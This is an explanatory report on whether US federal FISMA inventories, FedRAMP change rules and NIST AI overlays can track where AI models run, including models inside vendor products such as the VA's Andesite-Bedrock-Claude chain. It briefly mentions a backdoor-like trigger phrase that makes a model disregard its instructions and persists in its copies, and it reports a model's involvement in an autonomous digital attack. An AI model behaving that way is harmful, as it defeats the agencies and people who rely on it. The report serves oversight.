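# Can FISMA-style system inventories show where AI models and agents are running?

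## What does FISMA require agencies to list?

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) requires every United States federal agency to keep a list of its information systems, called the system inventory. Each agency must also run a programme to secure those systems, test it every year and report the results. Congress updated the law with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, sets the policy, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the technical standards.

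Congress wrote the inventory rule in 2002, when a typical agency system was a database and some programs on machines in a known building. Agencies now also use AI models, which people can copy like any other file, retrain, build into commercial products or call over the internet. Some act on their own for a few minutes and then stop. Whether the inventory can show where these models are running depends first on what the law requires agencies to list.

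### The inventory rule, clause by clause

The rule is subsection (c) of section 3505 in title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Assignment of tasks and deadlines*. It has four paragraphs.

Under paragraph (1), the head of each agency must develop and maintain an inventory of information systems "operated by or under the control of such agency". This phrase clearly covers systems that the agency's own staff run. The words "under the control of" also cover systems that someone else runs while the agency decides what they do. Section 3505 does not define control, and it is hard to say whether the phrase covers a commercial service that an agency merely subscribes to, because the agency controls its account and data but not the service.

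Paragraph (2) requires the agency to identify the interfaces between each system on the list and all other systems or networks, "including those not operated by or under the ...". An interface is a connection through which a system exchanges data with another system or network. So the agency has to record that a connection to an outside company exists, even though the company's system stays off the list.

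Paragraph (3) requires agencies to update the inventory at least once a year, so a system that runs only from February to October can start and stop between two lawful updates. Agencies must make the inventory available to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body. The paragraph does not give the public the same access, but the public can request an index of each agency's *major* information systems under the Freedom of Information Act.

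The inventory has to support five kinds of work:

- the agency's wider inventory of its information resources
- planning, budgeting for and buying information technology
- monitoring and testing security controls
- the public index of major systems
- records management

These are the needs of budget officers, security testers and archivists, and none of them requires finding every copy of a particular piece of software. Under paragraph (4), the Director of OMB issues guidance on the inventory requirements and oversees them, which leaves OMB considerable room to ask for more.

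### Two subsections with the same letter

Congress enacted this rule twice in less than a month. On 25 November 2002 President Bush signed the Homeland Security Act, which added a subsection (c) headed "Inventory of information systems". On 17 December he signed the E-Government Act, which added another subsection (c), headed "Inventory of major information systems". Apart from the word "major", the two subsections are practically identical. Neither act repealed the other's version, and the U.S. Code still contains both, with a footnote about the duplication.

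The effective dates added to the confusion. The Homeland Security Act was enacted first, but its version took effect 60 days later, in late January 2003, while the E-Government Act's version took effect immediately. In his *Statement on Signing the E-Government Act of 2002*, President Bush said the executive branch would treat the E-Government Act as permanently superseding the earlier act wherever the two amended the same provision differently. He did not mention section 3505(c), but it fits that description, and on this reading the duty covers only major systems. A signing statement cannot repeal a statute, so the broader text remains in the statute, but OMB has followed the narrower one. In Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016), its main policy on the subject, OMB tells agencies to inventory their "major information systems" and cites section 3505(c) as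 the authority.

Whether a system is major depends partly on cost and partly on judgement. Under the circular, a system qualifies if it belongs to a major acquisition or to an investment that needs "special management attention", or if it meets a separate statutory definition of a "major automated information system". An investment may need special attention, for example, because it is important to an agency's mission, has high costs, or plays a significant role in running the agency's programmes, finances or property. An inexpensive AI subscription could easily meet none of these criteria.

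Agencies had trouble with the word well before FISMA. In 1998 the advocacy group Public Citizen was suing OMB and six other agencies over their lists of systems, under an older inventory provision and the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Harris, in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Lew* (2000), found the older provision ambiguous and accepted OMB's view that it covered only major systems. But Harris found that five of the seven agencies had misapplied the definition. The official who compiled the US Trade Representative's list had left out systems that were cheap to maintain or that only one unit used. The Justice Department had told its components to omit e-mail and word processing. OMB had argued that its own word processing was an "application" running on separate computers and so not an information system, although testimony from one of its own officials indicated that those computers shared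 a network.

Harris also recorded Public Citizen's observation that the Justice Department's index had grown from 17 entries to 160 since June 1998. The department expanded it by asking each of its components for a list. The length of an inventory can thus depend as much on who asked, and how, as on what the agency owns. The word-processing dispute is a closer precedent for AI because it concerned a general-purpose tool on many desks that officials did not think of as a system.

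OMB's guidance makes the word "major" less important than the statute might suggest. In 2006 OMB told agencies that FISMA reporting covers systems and applications "whether major or non-major", and Circular A-130 confirms that FISMA's security requirements apply to every information system. An agency that listed only its major systems might therefore satisfy section 3505(c), as the executive branch reads it, but still be unable to show that it protects every system FISMA requires it to protect.

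### Systems that contractors run

Where outside companies are involved, agencies must also protect more than they must list. Section 3554 of the same title of the U.S. Code, *Federal agency responsibilities*, makes agency heads responsible for securing information that anyone collects or maintains on the agency's behalf, and any system "used or operated" by the agency, one of its contractors or another organisation acting for it. The listing requirement in section 3505(c) has no equivalent of "used" and does not mention contractors.

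The testing rule connects the two sections by requiring agencies to test, at least once a year, the controls of every system in "the inventory required under section 3505(c)". Read literally, this clause would not cover a contractor's system that nobody listed, even though the agency remained responsible for its security. But OMB, in its *FY 2009 Reporting Instructions for the Federal Information Security Management Act* (2009), told agencies to test all systems yearly, including those that contractors operate for them. It explained that FISMA's requirements apply to any system that processes agency information on the agency's behalf. The same rule covers software that a vendor hosts and rents out by subscription. The exception is equipment that is incidental to a contract. A contractor's own personnel system could qualify, provided that it uses no agency information and has no connection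 to an agency system.

OMB's May 2026 memorandum on security logs keeps this wider scope. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), the memorandum covers systems that agencies own or operate and those that third parties own or operate for them. It also grades agencies on their "visibility into system inventory". A vendor's AI service that handles an agency's data would therefore usually come under FISMA's security duties. Whether the service is listed separately in the inventory depends on what the agency counts as a system.

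### What counts as a system

The law defines an information system broadly, as "a discrete set of information resources" organised to collect, process, maintain, use, share, disseminate or dispose of information. These resources include staff, equipment and funds as well as technology.

Officials decide what counts as one entry on the list by drawing an authorization boundary. OMB defines the boundary as all the components of a system that one official will authorize for operation, excluding connected systems that are authorized separately. NIST's glossary lists *system boundary* as a synonym. The definition doesn't specify how big a system should be, and OMB states in a footnote that agencies have "significant flexibility" in deciding.

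Agencies have used their discretion over what to count as one system. In 2004 the Department of State listed its telegram delivery as one major system, while noting that it consisted of several systems, none of them major by itself. OMB has allowed agencies to assess small systems and applications as part of a larger one, subject to a risk assessment. The Energy Department's *Defining Information System for the Baseline Inventory* required the department's offices to assign every piece of information technology to a named system with a named owner, but warned that the resulting list need not match the department's list of FISMA systems one to one. An AI tool could therefore be listed under its own name at one agency and be covered only by an entry called "office network" at another, with both agencies following the rules.

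A senior federal official, called the authorizing official, decides whether a system may run. By granting an authorization to operate, the official explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, to individuals and to the country. Much of the inventory's practical value comes from this, because an official has agreed to be accountable for each authorized system.

Commercial cloud services also undergo a security assessment through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, so that many agencies can reuse a single assessment. FedRAMP's draft *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025) states that even after FedRAMP authorizes a service, each agency's own officials must still authorize it for their own use and environment. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) reports that data from the FedRAMP Marketplace,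 the programme's catalogue of services, now flows automatically into FISMA reporting to build a baseline inventory of the cloud services that agencies use. Each entry in that inventory is a service, which may offer dozens of AI models or none.

Two controls in NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, turn these duties into routine work. PM-5, "System Inventory", requires the organisation to list its systems and update the list at an interval it chooses. CM-8, "System Component Inventory", requires a list of the hardware and software inside each system. This component list must reflect the system accurately and count nothing twice, but the organisation decides how much detail it needs.

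OMB can also require detail about a particular class of component. In the 2025 guidance, OMB ordered agencies to keep an agency-wide inventory of internet-connected devices and industrial control equipment, including each item's make, model and a unique identifier such as a serial number. This is a precedent for listing one kind of component across all systems, but it covers physical objects, which are easier to tell apart than copies of a file.

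### An example: payroll and a bank

As a simplified example, suppose a department runs its own payroll using a database of employees, a program that calculates their pay and two servers. The manager in charge draws the boundary around these and rates the harm a breach would do as low, moderate or high on NIST's scale. Staff put in place the security controls required for that rating, and assessors test them. The authorizing official reads the results, accepts the remaining risk and signs the authorization to operate. The payroll system then goes into the inventory, typically with its name, owner, impact rating and authorization date. The fields vary because Section 3505(c) prescribes no form for an entry.

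Every two weeks the system sends a payment file to a bank. The bank's computers are outside the boundary and the department does not control them, but the department must still identify the interface. In 2009 OMB referred agencies to a NIST guide that recommends two documents for such a link. An interconnection security agreement sets out the technical and security requirements, and a memorandum of understanding divides the responsibilities between the two organisations. One or both organisations should review the link's controls at least once a year and whenever something significant changes.

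Using those documents, the department could, for example, record in an interface entry that the payroll system sends names, account numbers and amounts to the bank's payment gateway every two weeks over an encrypted connection, and that the agreement is due for review in March. A security officer could use this entry to see where salary data leaves the department, but it doesn't describe the programs the bank runs at its end. If the bank began screening payments for fraud with an AI model, the department could leave the entry unchanged.

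### The parts of an AI deployment

An AI model that writes text or code consists mainly of its *weights*, a very large file of numbers that a developer produces by training the model on data. To run the model, a computer loads the weights and repeatedly combines them with the user's input to produce an answer. Anyone with the file and strong enough hardware can do this. An exact copy of the file works as well as the original, and nothing in the numbers distinguishes one copy from another.

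The payroll office could start using a model in several ways. It could download an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can obtain and run, and install it on its own servers. It could instead send questions through an *API*, an interface that lets software send requests to a model running elsewhere and receive answers. The weights would then stay with the company that made them, and the office would never hold the model. The office could also *fine-tune* an existing model by training it further on old payroll queries. The resulting *fine-tuned model* has different weights from the original and quite possibly a different name.

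The office might also start using a model without intending to. If its payroll software supplier adds an AI assistant that explains payslips, the office is using an *embedded model*, a model built into another company's product. The supplier may not tell customers which model it is, and may replace it with another in a routine update.

Any of these models can become an *agent* when software runs it in a loop and gives it tools and credentials (passwords or keys for other systems). A chatbot can tell a clerk that an employee's bank details look wrong, but an agent with access to the database can, within a few minutes, correct them, message the employee and shut down.

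A *deployment* is a particular set of model weights served in a particular place for a particular user organisation. The same weights running on the department's servers and in a commercial cloud are two deployments. To learn where a model is running, an official has to find its deployments, but neither version of section 3505(c) mentions deployments or anything like them.

### Three questions for one list

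People use an inventory to answer at least three questions, and an agency can have a good answer to one and no answer to the others.

Section 3505(c) requires each agency to keep an inventory of the major information systems it operates or controls. How complete the inventory is depends on how the agency interprets "major" and "control", and how detailed it is depends on where officials have drawn the system boundaries.

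The authorization process assigns an accountable official to each system, which FISMA's inventory clause does not do. That official is responsible for everything inside the system's boundary, including any AI model that nobody has listed separately.

Officials might need to know where a given model is running because researchers have found a dangerous flaw in it, or because the government has decided to stop using its maker's products. They would have to account for copies on agency servers, fine-tuned versions under other names, calls through an API and models embedded in vendors' software. Agencies keep a separate yearly list of AI use cases, which records what they use AI for but may not name the model. A component list under CM-8 could show where weights are stored on an agency's own machines, but only if someone decided to record them as a component. If the model runs on a vendor's machines,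 the FISMA inventory may contain only an interface entry naming the vendor.

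## Can a system boundary be drawn around a model?

An AI model would be easy to find in a FISMA inventory if it had its own entry, but an official would first have to draw an authorization boundary around it. OMB gives agencies wide discretion over boundaries, and NIST provides criteria to guide them. These criteria suit some of the things people call "the model" much better than others.

### NIST's criteria

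NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2) gives the criteria for drawing a system boundary. The boundary marks what an agency agrees to protect. The agency draws it while preparing a system for authorization, before choosing the system's security controls.

Common management matters most. According to NIST, the elements inside a boundary are "generally under the same direct management", which means that someone has budgetary, programmatic or operational authority over them and is accountable for them. NIST then lists other reasons for putting elements together:

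- they support the same mission or business functions
- they have similar operating characteristics and similar security and privacy requirements
- they handle similar types of information, for example information at the same impact level
- they are in the same environment or, if the system is spread over several places, in similar ones

NIST joins these criteria with "or", so a system need not meet them all, and says they should not limit an agency's flexibility. It also warns that a boundary drawn too broadly makes risks needlessly complicated to manage, while one drawn too narrowly adds to the number of systems the agency must manage and pay for separately. An agency that gave every model its own entry could soon have dozens of extra authorizations to manage.

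Supporting systems, such as a shared login service, stay outside the boundary. But NIST also holds the authorizing official accountable for the use of "systems, components, and services from external providers". Officials can authorize a system for operation or for use, so an agency can take formal responsibility for using a service it does not run.

### Weights, endpoints, products and agent runs

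People use the word "model" for a file of weights, the service that runs the file, a product built on that service, and sometimes a single run of an agent.

A copy of the weights on an agency server has one manager, so it can sit inside a boundary. But it has no users, logs or access rules of its own, so it is better to treat it as a component of a system. NIST's AI security project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, gives model weights as an example of a system component. All the copies of a popular open-weight model, taken together, fail nearly every criterion for a boundary. They have different managers, serve different missions and process anything from press releases to medical records.

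An *endpoint* is a running service at a network address that loads the weights, accepts requests and returns answers. It includes servers, software, access rules and the staff who look after them. One organisation normally runs all of this in one environment, so an endpoint fits the criteria well. An agency that runs its own endpoint can authorize it as a system or as part of one. A company's endpoint has an equally clear boundary, but it may serve thousands of customers, and the company manages nearly everything inside it.

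A product such as ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for organisations, adds accounts, stored files and administrators' controls to a model. The system boundary can also sensibly be drawn around the product, which is what an agency buys and FedRAMP assesses. But one product can use several models, and several products can use the same model, so nobody can work out a list of models from a list of products alone.

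A single agent run fits the criteria least well. To correct an employee's bank details, for example, an agent might read the payroll database, call a model in a company's cloud and send a message through the e-mail system. The run has one purpose and perhaps one person who started it, but it crosses three boundaries in a few minutes, and no official could assess and authorize it before it ended. An agency can instead authorize the software that starts the runs and treat each run as something that system does.

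### The argument against a boundary

A sceptic about FISMA-style inventories could argue as follows:

1. An authorization boundary encloses things that one authority answers for.
2. The copies of a model fall under many authorities.
3. Therefore, no authorization boundary encloses the model.

The argument holds only if "the model" means the weights, wherever anyone has copied them. That meaning is reasonable, because an official who wants to find every use of a flawed model is looking for every copy of its weights.

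Premise 1 mostly holds. NIST's word "generally" allows exceptions, and an authorizing official can accept the risk of a service that outsiders run. But the official is then answering for the agency's use of the service. An official at the Department of Agriculture cannot accept risk on behalf of a hospital that runs the same weights.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how the developer distributes the model. It is clearly true of open-weight models. But a developer that keeps its weights secret and serves the model only from its own machines is responsible for every authorized copy, and someone could draw a system boundary around all of them. This would not help the inventory much, because the boundary would be the company's, and FISMA requires agencies to list systems.

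Defenders of the inventory can accept that a model has no system boundary of its own and argue that it doesn't need one. Operating systems and databases also exist in many copies under different managers, and agencies have never had to draw a boundary around Windows to comply with FISMA. They list the systems that contain such software. When researchers find a flaw in a database program, security staff check their component lists or scan their networks for the affected version, and each system's owner installs the fix. On this view, a model is another component, so an agency that uses one in its payroll system would draw the boundary around that system and include the model in its component list.

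NIST takes much the same position. Its *COSAiS Use Cases*, which describes NIST's plans for AI security controls, says that organisations can manage the risks to AI systems with "methods similar to those required for any type of software".

This is a good reply to the argument as stated, but it leaves open whether an agency can in practice keep that line in the component list accurate as easily for a model as for a database.

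### How models differ from databases

Remote hosting makes a model harder to record in an agency's component list. A scanner can usually read the version number of a database on the agency's own machines, but if a model runs on a company's machines, the list may record only the program that calls it. This is a problem with cloud services in general, since agencies have the same difficulty seeing what runs underneath the databases they rent in the cloud.

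As with other online software, a provider can release a new version of a model by replacing the weights while the address and product name stay the same. But the customer can assume less about how the new version will behave. A new version of a database should return the same salary for an employee as the old one did, and the customer can treat any other result as a fault. A new version of a model may answer the same question differently without anyone having made a mistake. If the payroll office tested a model on 500 old queries in March, it would have to repeat the test to know how a replacement performs in June.

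The most important difference is that training stores a model's learned behaviour in its weights. Two offices can still get different results from the same model by giving it different instructions and tools. But if training has left a hidden flaw, such as a phrase that makes the model disregard its instructions, every exact copy has the flaw, and a fine-tuned version may well keep it. The customer usually can't install a small fix, but it can filter the model's inputs and outputs, retrain the model, or replace it.

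A flaw in an ordinary software library also carries into every product that includes the library, but security staff can often trace the library by its name and version number or by comparing files. Fine-tuning changes a model's file and often its name, so both methods can miss a model fine-tuned from a flawed one.

FISMA can therefore work without a boundary around the model, but only if each system's records name the model, its version and, if it was fine-tuned, the original model. Section 3505(c) requires none of this. For models in commercial clouds, the agency would have to get this information from the provider, and FedRAMP's rules largely determine what the provider must document and disclose.

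### FedRAMP replaces the boundary with a test

FedRAMP spent years trying to define the boundary of a cloud service. JD Supra's *Watch Your Boundaries* describes a draft of its guidance that let providers use external services but told them to document those services in the authorization boundary. An agency's authorizing official had to review interconnections to make sure that federal data leaving the provider's system was adequately protected. Mondaq's *Third Time's the Charm* (2022) reports that FedRAMP released version 3.0 of the guidance for comment in September 2022. By January 2025 it had not issued a final version, although boundary guidance was its "most frequently requested policy update", according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Releases New Draft Authorization Boundary Guidance* (2025).

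FedRAMP released another draft that month, *RFC-0004 Boundary Policy*, which dealt with AI directly. It barred providers from reusing federal information for shared purposes without the agency's agreement, and FedScoop's *FedRAMP looks to tighten necessary authorizations in policy draft* reports that this also applied to machine-learning models trained on such information. The draft also barred systems outside the boundary from directly accessing federal information. A strict reading would have stopped an outside company's model from reading an agency's prompts unless the provider brought the model inside the boundary.

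FedRAMP abandoned the boundary three months later in its next draft, RFC-0005. It argued that the term caused confusion because an agency's own boundary always includes resources from the agency's environment as well as the cloud service. It proposed that assessors instead examine any resource that handled federal information or was likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that information.

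Under the draft, if FedRAMP had already authorized an external service, assessors would look only at how the provider configured and used it. Otherwise, they would examine every aspect of the service that met the test. A May 2025 version, FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025), let providers use the test "in place of a traditional FedRAMP Boundary".

The current text is FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), part of the Consolidated Rules that FedRAMP launched on 24 June 2026. Providers must identify "all information resources that are likely to handle federal customer data", along with any that are likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the data. Together, these resources make up the cloud service. If a third party's resource meets the test, the provider must document:

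- its general usage and configuration
- why the provider uses it
- the measures that reduce its potential impact on federal customer data
- any compensating controls that do the same

The rule has applied since 4 July 2026 to new applicants for 20x, FedRAMP's newer type of certification, which relies mainly on measured outcomes. From 1 January 2027 it will also apply to new applicants for Rev5, the older type based on written plans, and to services that already hold either certification. Those existing services have a grace period until their next independent assessment begins.

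Under this test, a model that reads an agency's prompts is in scope. FedRAMP (2026) defines federal customer data as the electronic material that agencies and their authorized users put into a cloud service, which includes prompts. If another company runs the model, the cloud provider has to explain how and why it uses that company's service. A careful provider would name the model in that explanation, but the rule does not require a name or version.

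FedRAMP generally does not cover software that a provider delivers for installation on an agency's own systems. Its rules could therefore cover a model in the cloud but not the desktop program an employee uses to reach it.

FedRAMP also now calls its approval "certification" rather than "authorization". FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* attributes "significant confusion" to the earlier use of terms for federal systems to describe commercial clouds. Agencies still have to draw their own boundary around any system that uses a certified service. FedRAMP's test determines what assessors examine at the provider, but an agency's inventory can remain as vague about the model as before.

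### Six cases

An agency could start using a model in any of six ways, and each would leave a different record. The last column shows the minimum that would be recorded, but an agency or provider may record more.

| Case | System listed | Boundary | Is the model named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on an agency server | The agency system that includes the server | The agency's boundary encloses the weights and the software that runs them | Only if staff record the weights as a component |
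| Commercial API in an authorized cloud | The agency system that makes the calls; the cloud service may have its own entry | The agency's boundary encloses its program, keys and settings; the provider's service contains the model | Not necessarily in the inventory, but usually in the agency's code |
| Vendor adds a model to software already in use | The existing system | Often unchanged on paper, even if data now goes to another company | No; a notice from the vendor may mention it |
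| Fine-tuned copy hosted by the provider | The agency system that uses it | The provider's service contains the new weights | Perhaps, under a name that does not reveal the original |
| New version behind the same service | The existing system | Unchanged | The entry may name only the product |
| Employee's personal account | None | None | No |

Open-weight models on an agency server are the simplest case, because staff can inspect the machine and correct the inventory. When an agency uses a commercial API, its program usually has to name a model in each request, so staff can often find the name in code or logs even if the inventory omits it. But some names refer to whichever version is current, and in those cases the code does not identify the weights.

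When a vendor adds a model to existing cloud software, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) treats the new AI capability as a "transformative" change if it affects federal customer data differently from existing features. Using a new third-party service or training on the data would count. The provider must then announce its initial plans at least 30 business days before it starts and its final plans at least 10 business days before. It must notify customers again within five business days of finishing the change, and once more within five business days of completing any checks. It doesn't have to wait for permission unless FedRAMP has imposed special conditions on it. FedRAMP doesn't cover software that runs on the agency's own machines, so the agency has to rely on its contract or the vendor's release notes to learn about changes there.

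A fine-tuned copy is harder to place. Suppose the payroll office uploads 5,000 old queries, and the provider trains a private version of its model on them. The queries are federal customer data because the agency supplied them. It is less clear whether the new weights are too, since the provider's machines produced them. The weights still seem to meet the test for assessment, because they might reproduce salary details from the queries, and a leak would then expose the agency's data.

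When an office fine-tunes a copy of a model, the agency's inventory may show nothing new. If the service already offered fine-tuning when the agency authorized it, another copy changes neither the service nor its boundary. The office might also name the copy "payroll-helper", so a search for the original model's name would miss it.

An inventory compiled from authorizations can't include an employee's personal account, however carefully the agency draws its system boundaries. If an employee pastes an official letter into a chatbot at home, the agency has no contract with the provider for that account, and no authorizing official has accepted the risk. The agency would have to learn of the account from the employee or by monitoring its own network and devices, which might not detect activity on a home computer.

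### A new model in an old product

In the summer of 2026, a new model version became available to agencies through a service they could already use. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a review by the Trump administration. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reported that it was the first leading American model released through a government access process. By 4 August, agencies could use GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). An agency that listed ChatGPT Enterprise by name could leave its inventory entry unchanged.

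FedRAMP's change rules require a provider to sort each significant change by type. A change that would move the whole service to a different certification class needs a new assessment. Transformative changes need advance notice, while routine recurring changes, such as regular patches, need no notice. Everything else is "adaptive", and the provider must notify FedRAMP and the agencies that use the service within 10 business days after finishing the change.

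FedRAMP lists "adding models to existing approved AI services" as an example of an adaptive change, provided that this does not expose federal customer data to new services. GPT-5.6 appears to fit, since OpenAI was adding its own model to its own product. If OpenAI finished the change on 4 August, a notice on 18 August would have been in time, and agency staff could have used the model for two weeks before their security officers received the notice. If the change had been transformative, the first notice would have been due around 22 June, more than two weeks before the public release.

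Services that were already certified could adopt these rules from 4 July 2026, but they do not have to follow them until 1 January 2027, after which there is a grace period. Under the older Rev5 process, a provider had to ask for permission before making a significant change. In February, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers could switch to notifications and set a goal to move most Rev5 providers to them by the end of the year. OpenAI's obligations in August therefore depended on its type of certification and whether it had already switched to notifications.

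FedRAMP dropped the permission requirement because it had been one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services. An agency on a separate version can end up with older software than commercial customers have, and FedRAMP wanted the government to get new capabilities "without undue delay". The drawback is that models inside an authorized product can now change at a commercial pace.

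The notices could help an agency track model changes. Each must include the service's FedRAMP identifier, a short description of the change, the reason for it and its effect on customers. Providers must supply the notices in a machine-readable format and keep 12 months of them available. An agency could import them into its inventory and record the date each new model arrived. But the required fields do not include a model name or version, so this would work only if providers put those details in the description. The agency might also need to keep its own copies to reconstruct which models it was using more than a year earlier.

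Providers must also send agencies a quarterly report that lists transformative changes and all the agencies that use the service directly, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The report need not list a new model that counts as an adaptive change. The list of agencies is more useful, because an official who wanted to know which agencies used ChatGPT Enterprise could start with that list instead of searching every agency's inventory. But it leaves out agencies that reach the same model through another vendor's product.

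A more basic weakness is that FedRAMP's examples classify a new model mainly by where the data goes, much less by how the model behaves. Kelley notes that GPT-5.6 reached agencies weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. A security officer might reasonably want to know this before giving the model access to agency files, even if no data went to a new company.

The rules leave some room for such concerns. FedRAMP defines an adaptive change as one that introduces no "substantive potential security risks" needing in-depth assessment, so a provider could decide that a particular model was too risky for this category. But the provider makes that decision, and must keep records of its reasoning for FedRAMP to check. If it prefers the lighter category, it can cite FedRAMP's own example.

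Smaller updates are even less clear, such as when a provider retrains a model slightly and keeps its name. If this counts as "adding models", agencies should get a notice within 10 business days. If it is a routine improvement, like the regular code fixes in FedRAMP's examples, the provider should not send a formal notice. Under the second reading, an agency trying to record which weights it uses would not see some changes.

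### NIST's AI overlays

NIST could fill some of these gaps through its *control overlays*, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to a particular technology or situation. It published a concept paper on overlays for AI in August 2025. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, after an executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

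The project has five proposed use cases: generative AI, which produces text or images; predictive AI, which estimates outcomes, such as whether a machine will break down; single agents; groups of agents; and the work of AI developers. They are divided first by what the AI does and then by where the model runs. An annotated outline from NIST (2026) for the predictive overlay covers two examples, equipment maintenance and job applicant screening, each with a model on the organisation's own premises and with one hosted by a third party. In a blog post for the technology company Pellera, Abaya describes the same split in the plans for generative AI.

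Open weights on an agency server belong on the "on-premises" side. A commercial API, a fine-tuned copy hosted by a provider and a new model version behind an existing service belong on the "third-party" side. The split is less helpful when a vendor adds a model to existing software without telling the agency, because the agency is unlikely to consult an AI overlay for a product it does not know contains AI. A personal account also falls outside the split, because no official has decided to adopt it.

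The outline also shows that NIST had planned to change little about inventories. Its lists of controls for the predictive overlay include change control, the exchange of information with other systems and provenance (a record of where components come from), but not CM-8, the control on component inventories, or PM-5, the control on system inventories. NIST describes the lists as incomplete and assumes that organisations already have its standard controls for moderate-impact systems, which include CM-8, so agencies would still need a component list. But the outline gives no advice on how to enter a model in that list, such as whether to record a version, a file's digital fingerprint or the original model behind a fine-tuned copy. The provenance control might eventually supply some of this advice.

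NIST had planned to publish a full draft of the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, release further drafts during 2026 and 2027, and finish the series in 2027. When it renamed the project in October, the January outline was still the latest overlay text on the project's page. Agencies adopting chatbots and agents in late 2026 had only the concept paper's proposals for those uses.

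## What do interface records show when a model sits inside a vendor's product?

When a vendor builds a model into its product, the agency's interface entry may name only the vendor, even if the model runs on the machines of a company the agency has never dealt with. How much of this arrangement the records show depends on which connections the agency has to record.

### Systems as points, interfaces as lines

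Section 3505(c) requires an agency to inventory its own information systems (or, as OMB reads the law, its major ones) and every interface between them and other systems, whoever runs those. The inventory should therefore include the payroll system's interface with its software supplier's system. It need not include the supplier's interface with a model company, because neither of those systems belongs to the agency.

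An official who asks where model M is running for the agency wants to find every agency system that uses M, directly or through other systems. If the payroll system calls M directly, the inventory records that connection. But if the payroll system connects to a supplier that calls M, the inventory records only the connection between the payroll system and the supplier.

Agencies could not fix this by pooling their inventories, because the combined diagram would show every recorded connection to a government system but none between companies. Monitoring an agency's own network would not reveal the connections between companies either, since that traffic never crosses it. Only the companies know about those connections. In principle, the model's developer could tell its direct customers about a flaw, and they could tell theirs, until the warning reached every affected agency. But if one company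 didn't pass the warning on, its customers and everyone they supply would miss it.

A complete diagram could also show a path from an agency to a model that never handles the agency's requests, because a cloud service may offer dozens of models to thousands of customers. To rule this out, the official would need to know which model serves which customer.

### Andesite, Amazon and Claude

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) disclosed a chain of this kind in its 2025 AI use-case inventory. According to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, the VA attributed one use in its Cybersecurity Operations Center to the company Andesite AI. The VA wrote that Andesite was using "AWS Bedrock (via Claude Sonnet)" to help review possible incidents and conduct investigations. Bedrock is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that, according to AWS, offers a choice of models from leading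 AI companies "through a single API". Claude Sonnet is a line of models made by Anthropic.

The table shows what the VA would have to record about the same chain if it relied only on the interface entries in its system inventory.

| Link | Must the VA record it? | What an entry could contain | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA security system to Andesite | Yes, if the security system is on the list | Andesite's name, the kinds of data sent, the protections on the connection | That Andesite uses a model at all |
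| Andesite to Bedrock | Only if the VA counts Andesite's platform as a system under its control | Amazon's name and the data that Andesite passes on | Which of Bedrock's models Andesite calls |
| Bedrock to Claude Sonnet | No | There would be no entry | The model's name and version |

Whether the VA has to record the link from Andesite to Bedrock depends on how it interprets "control". If the VA treats Andesite's platform as a commercial service to which it subscribes, the link is between two companies and stays out of the inventory. If it treats the platform as a system that Andesite runs under the VA's control, the platform counts as one of the VA's own systems, and the VA has to identify its interface with Amazon. Two agencies could therefore buy the same product but classify it differently, and only one would record the vendor's link to Amazon.

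The link from Bedrock to Claude is different because Amazon runs the models on Bedrock in its own accounts. According to Amazon, the companies that developed the models cannot see customers' prompts. Claude is therefore a component of Amazon's service, and no data has to travel to Anthropic. Even if a law required companies to report all their interfaces, this link would go unreported unless the law also required them to list what runs inside their systems.

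The VA described the whole chain in a few words, so recording it is easy once somebody knows it. But its description didn't specify the version of Claude Sonnet, whereas NASA's inventory listed Sonnet 3.5 for two chatbots. FedScoop also found that some agencies' disclosures name neither the model nor its maker, and noted that agencies might list uses of Claude under a cloud provider or another vendor. Such omissions became important in 2026, when the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

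An agency with its own Bedrock account can identify its models more precisely. The Census Bureau's *Bedrock Inventory Information* is a request form for a project to test and maintain data software with AI agents. It lists the requested models by identifier, such as "anthropic.claude-4.5-sonnet", and separates those available in Amazon's government cloud from older ones that staff could no longer enable. Because the form records a request, it does not prove which models the project later ran. The project's staff could name exact models because they were choosing them, whereas the VA's staff may not have chosen the models in Andesite's product.

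### How visibility falls with distance

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how quickly models become harder for an agency to see as they get further from its vendor. Suppose the agency always knows its own vendor, and each link beyond that vendor is disclosed with probability *p*, independently of the others. The agency can see a model *n* links beyond its vendor only if all *n* links are disclosed, which has probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.8, the agency would see a model one link back 80% of the time, two links back 64%, and three links back 51%.

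Claude is two links beyond Andesite. If an agency had 50 products with chains of that length, it would on average identify the model in 32 of them. That might be acceptable for a yearly survey, but an official who must certify that no product uses a certain model would need to identify the model in all 50, and the probability of that is practically zero.

Links in real chains are probably not independent. If one contract term binds every company in a chain, they may all disclose or all fail to. In the extreme case, where each chain is disclosed either fully or not at all, the agency would see 80% of the models however long the chains were. If the links were independent, companies would have to disclose each one about 97% of the time for an agency to see three links back in 90% of cases. A disclosure duty that binds every company handling the data can therefore achieve more than a general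 improvement in vendors' habits.

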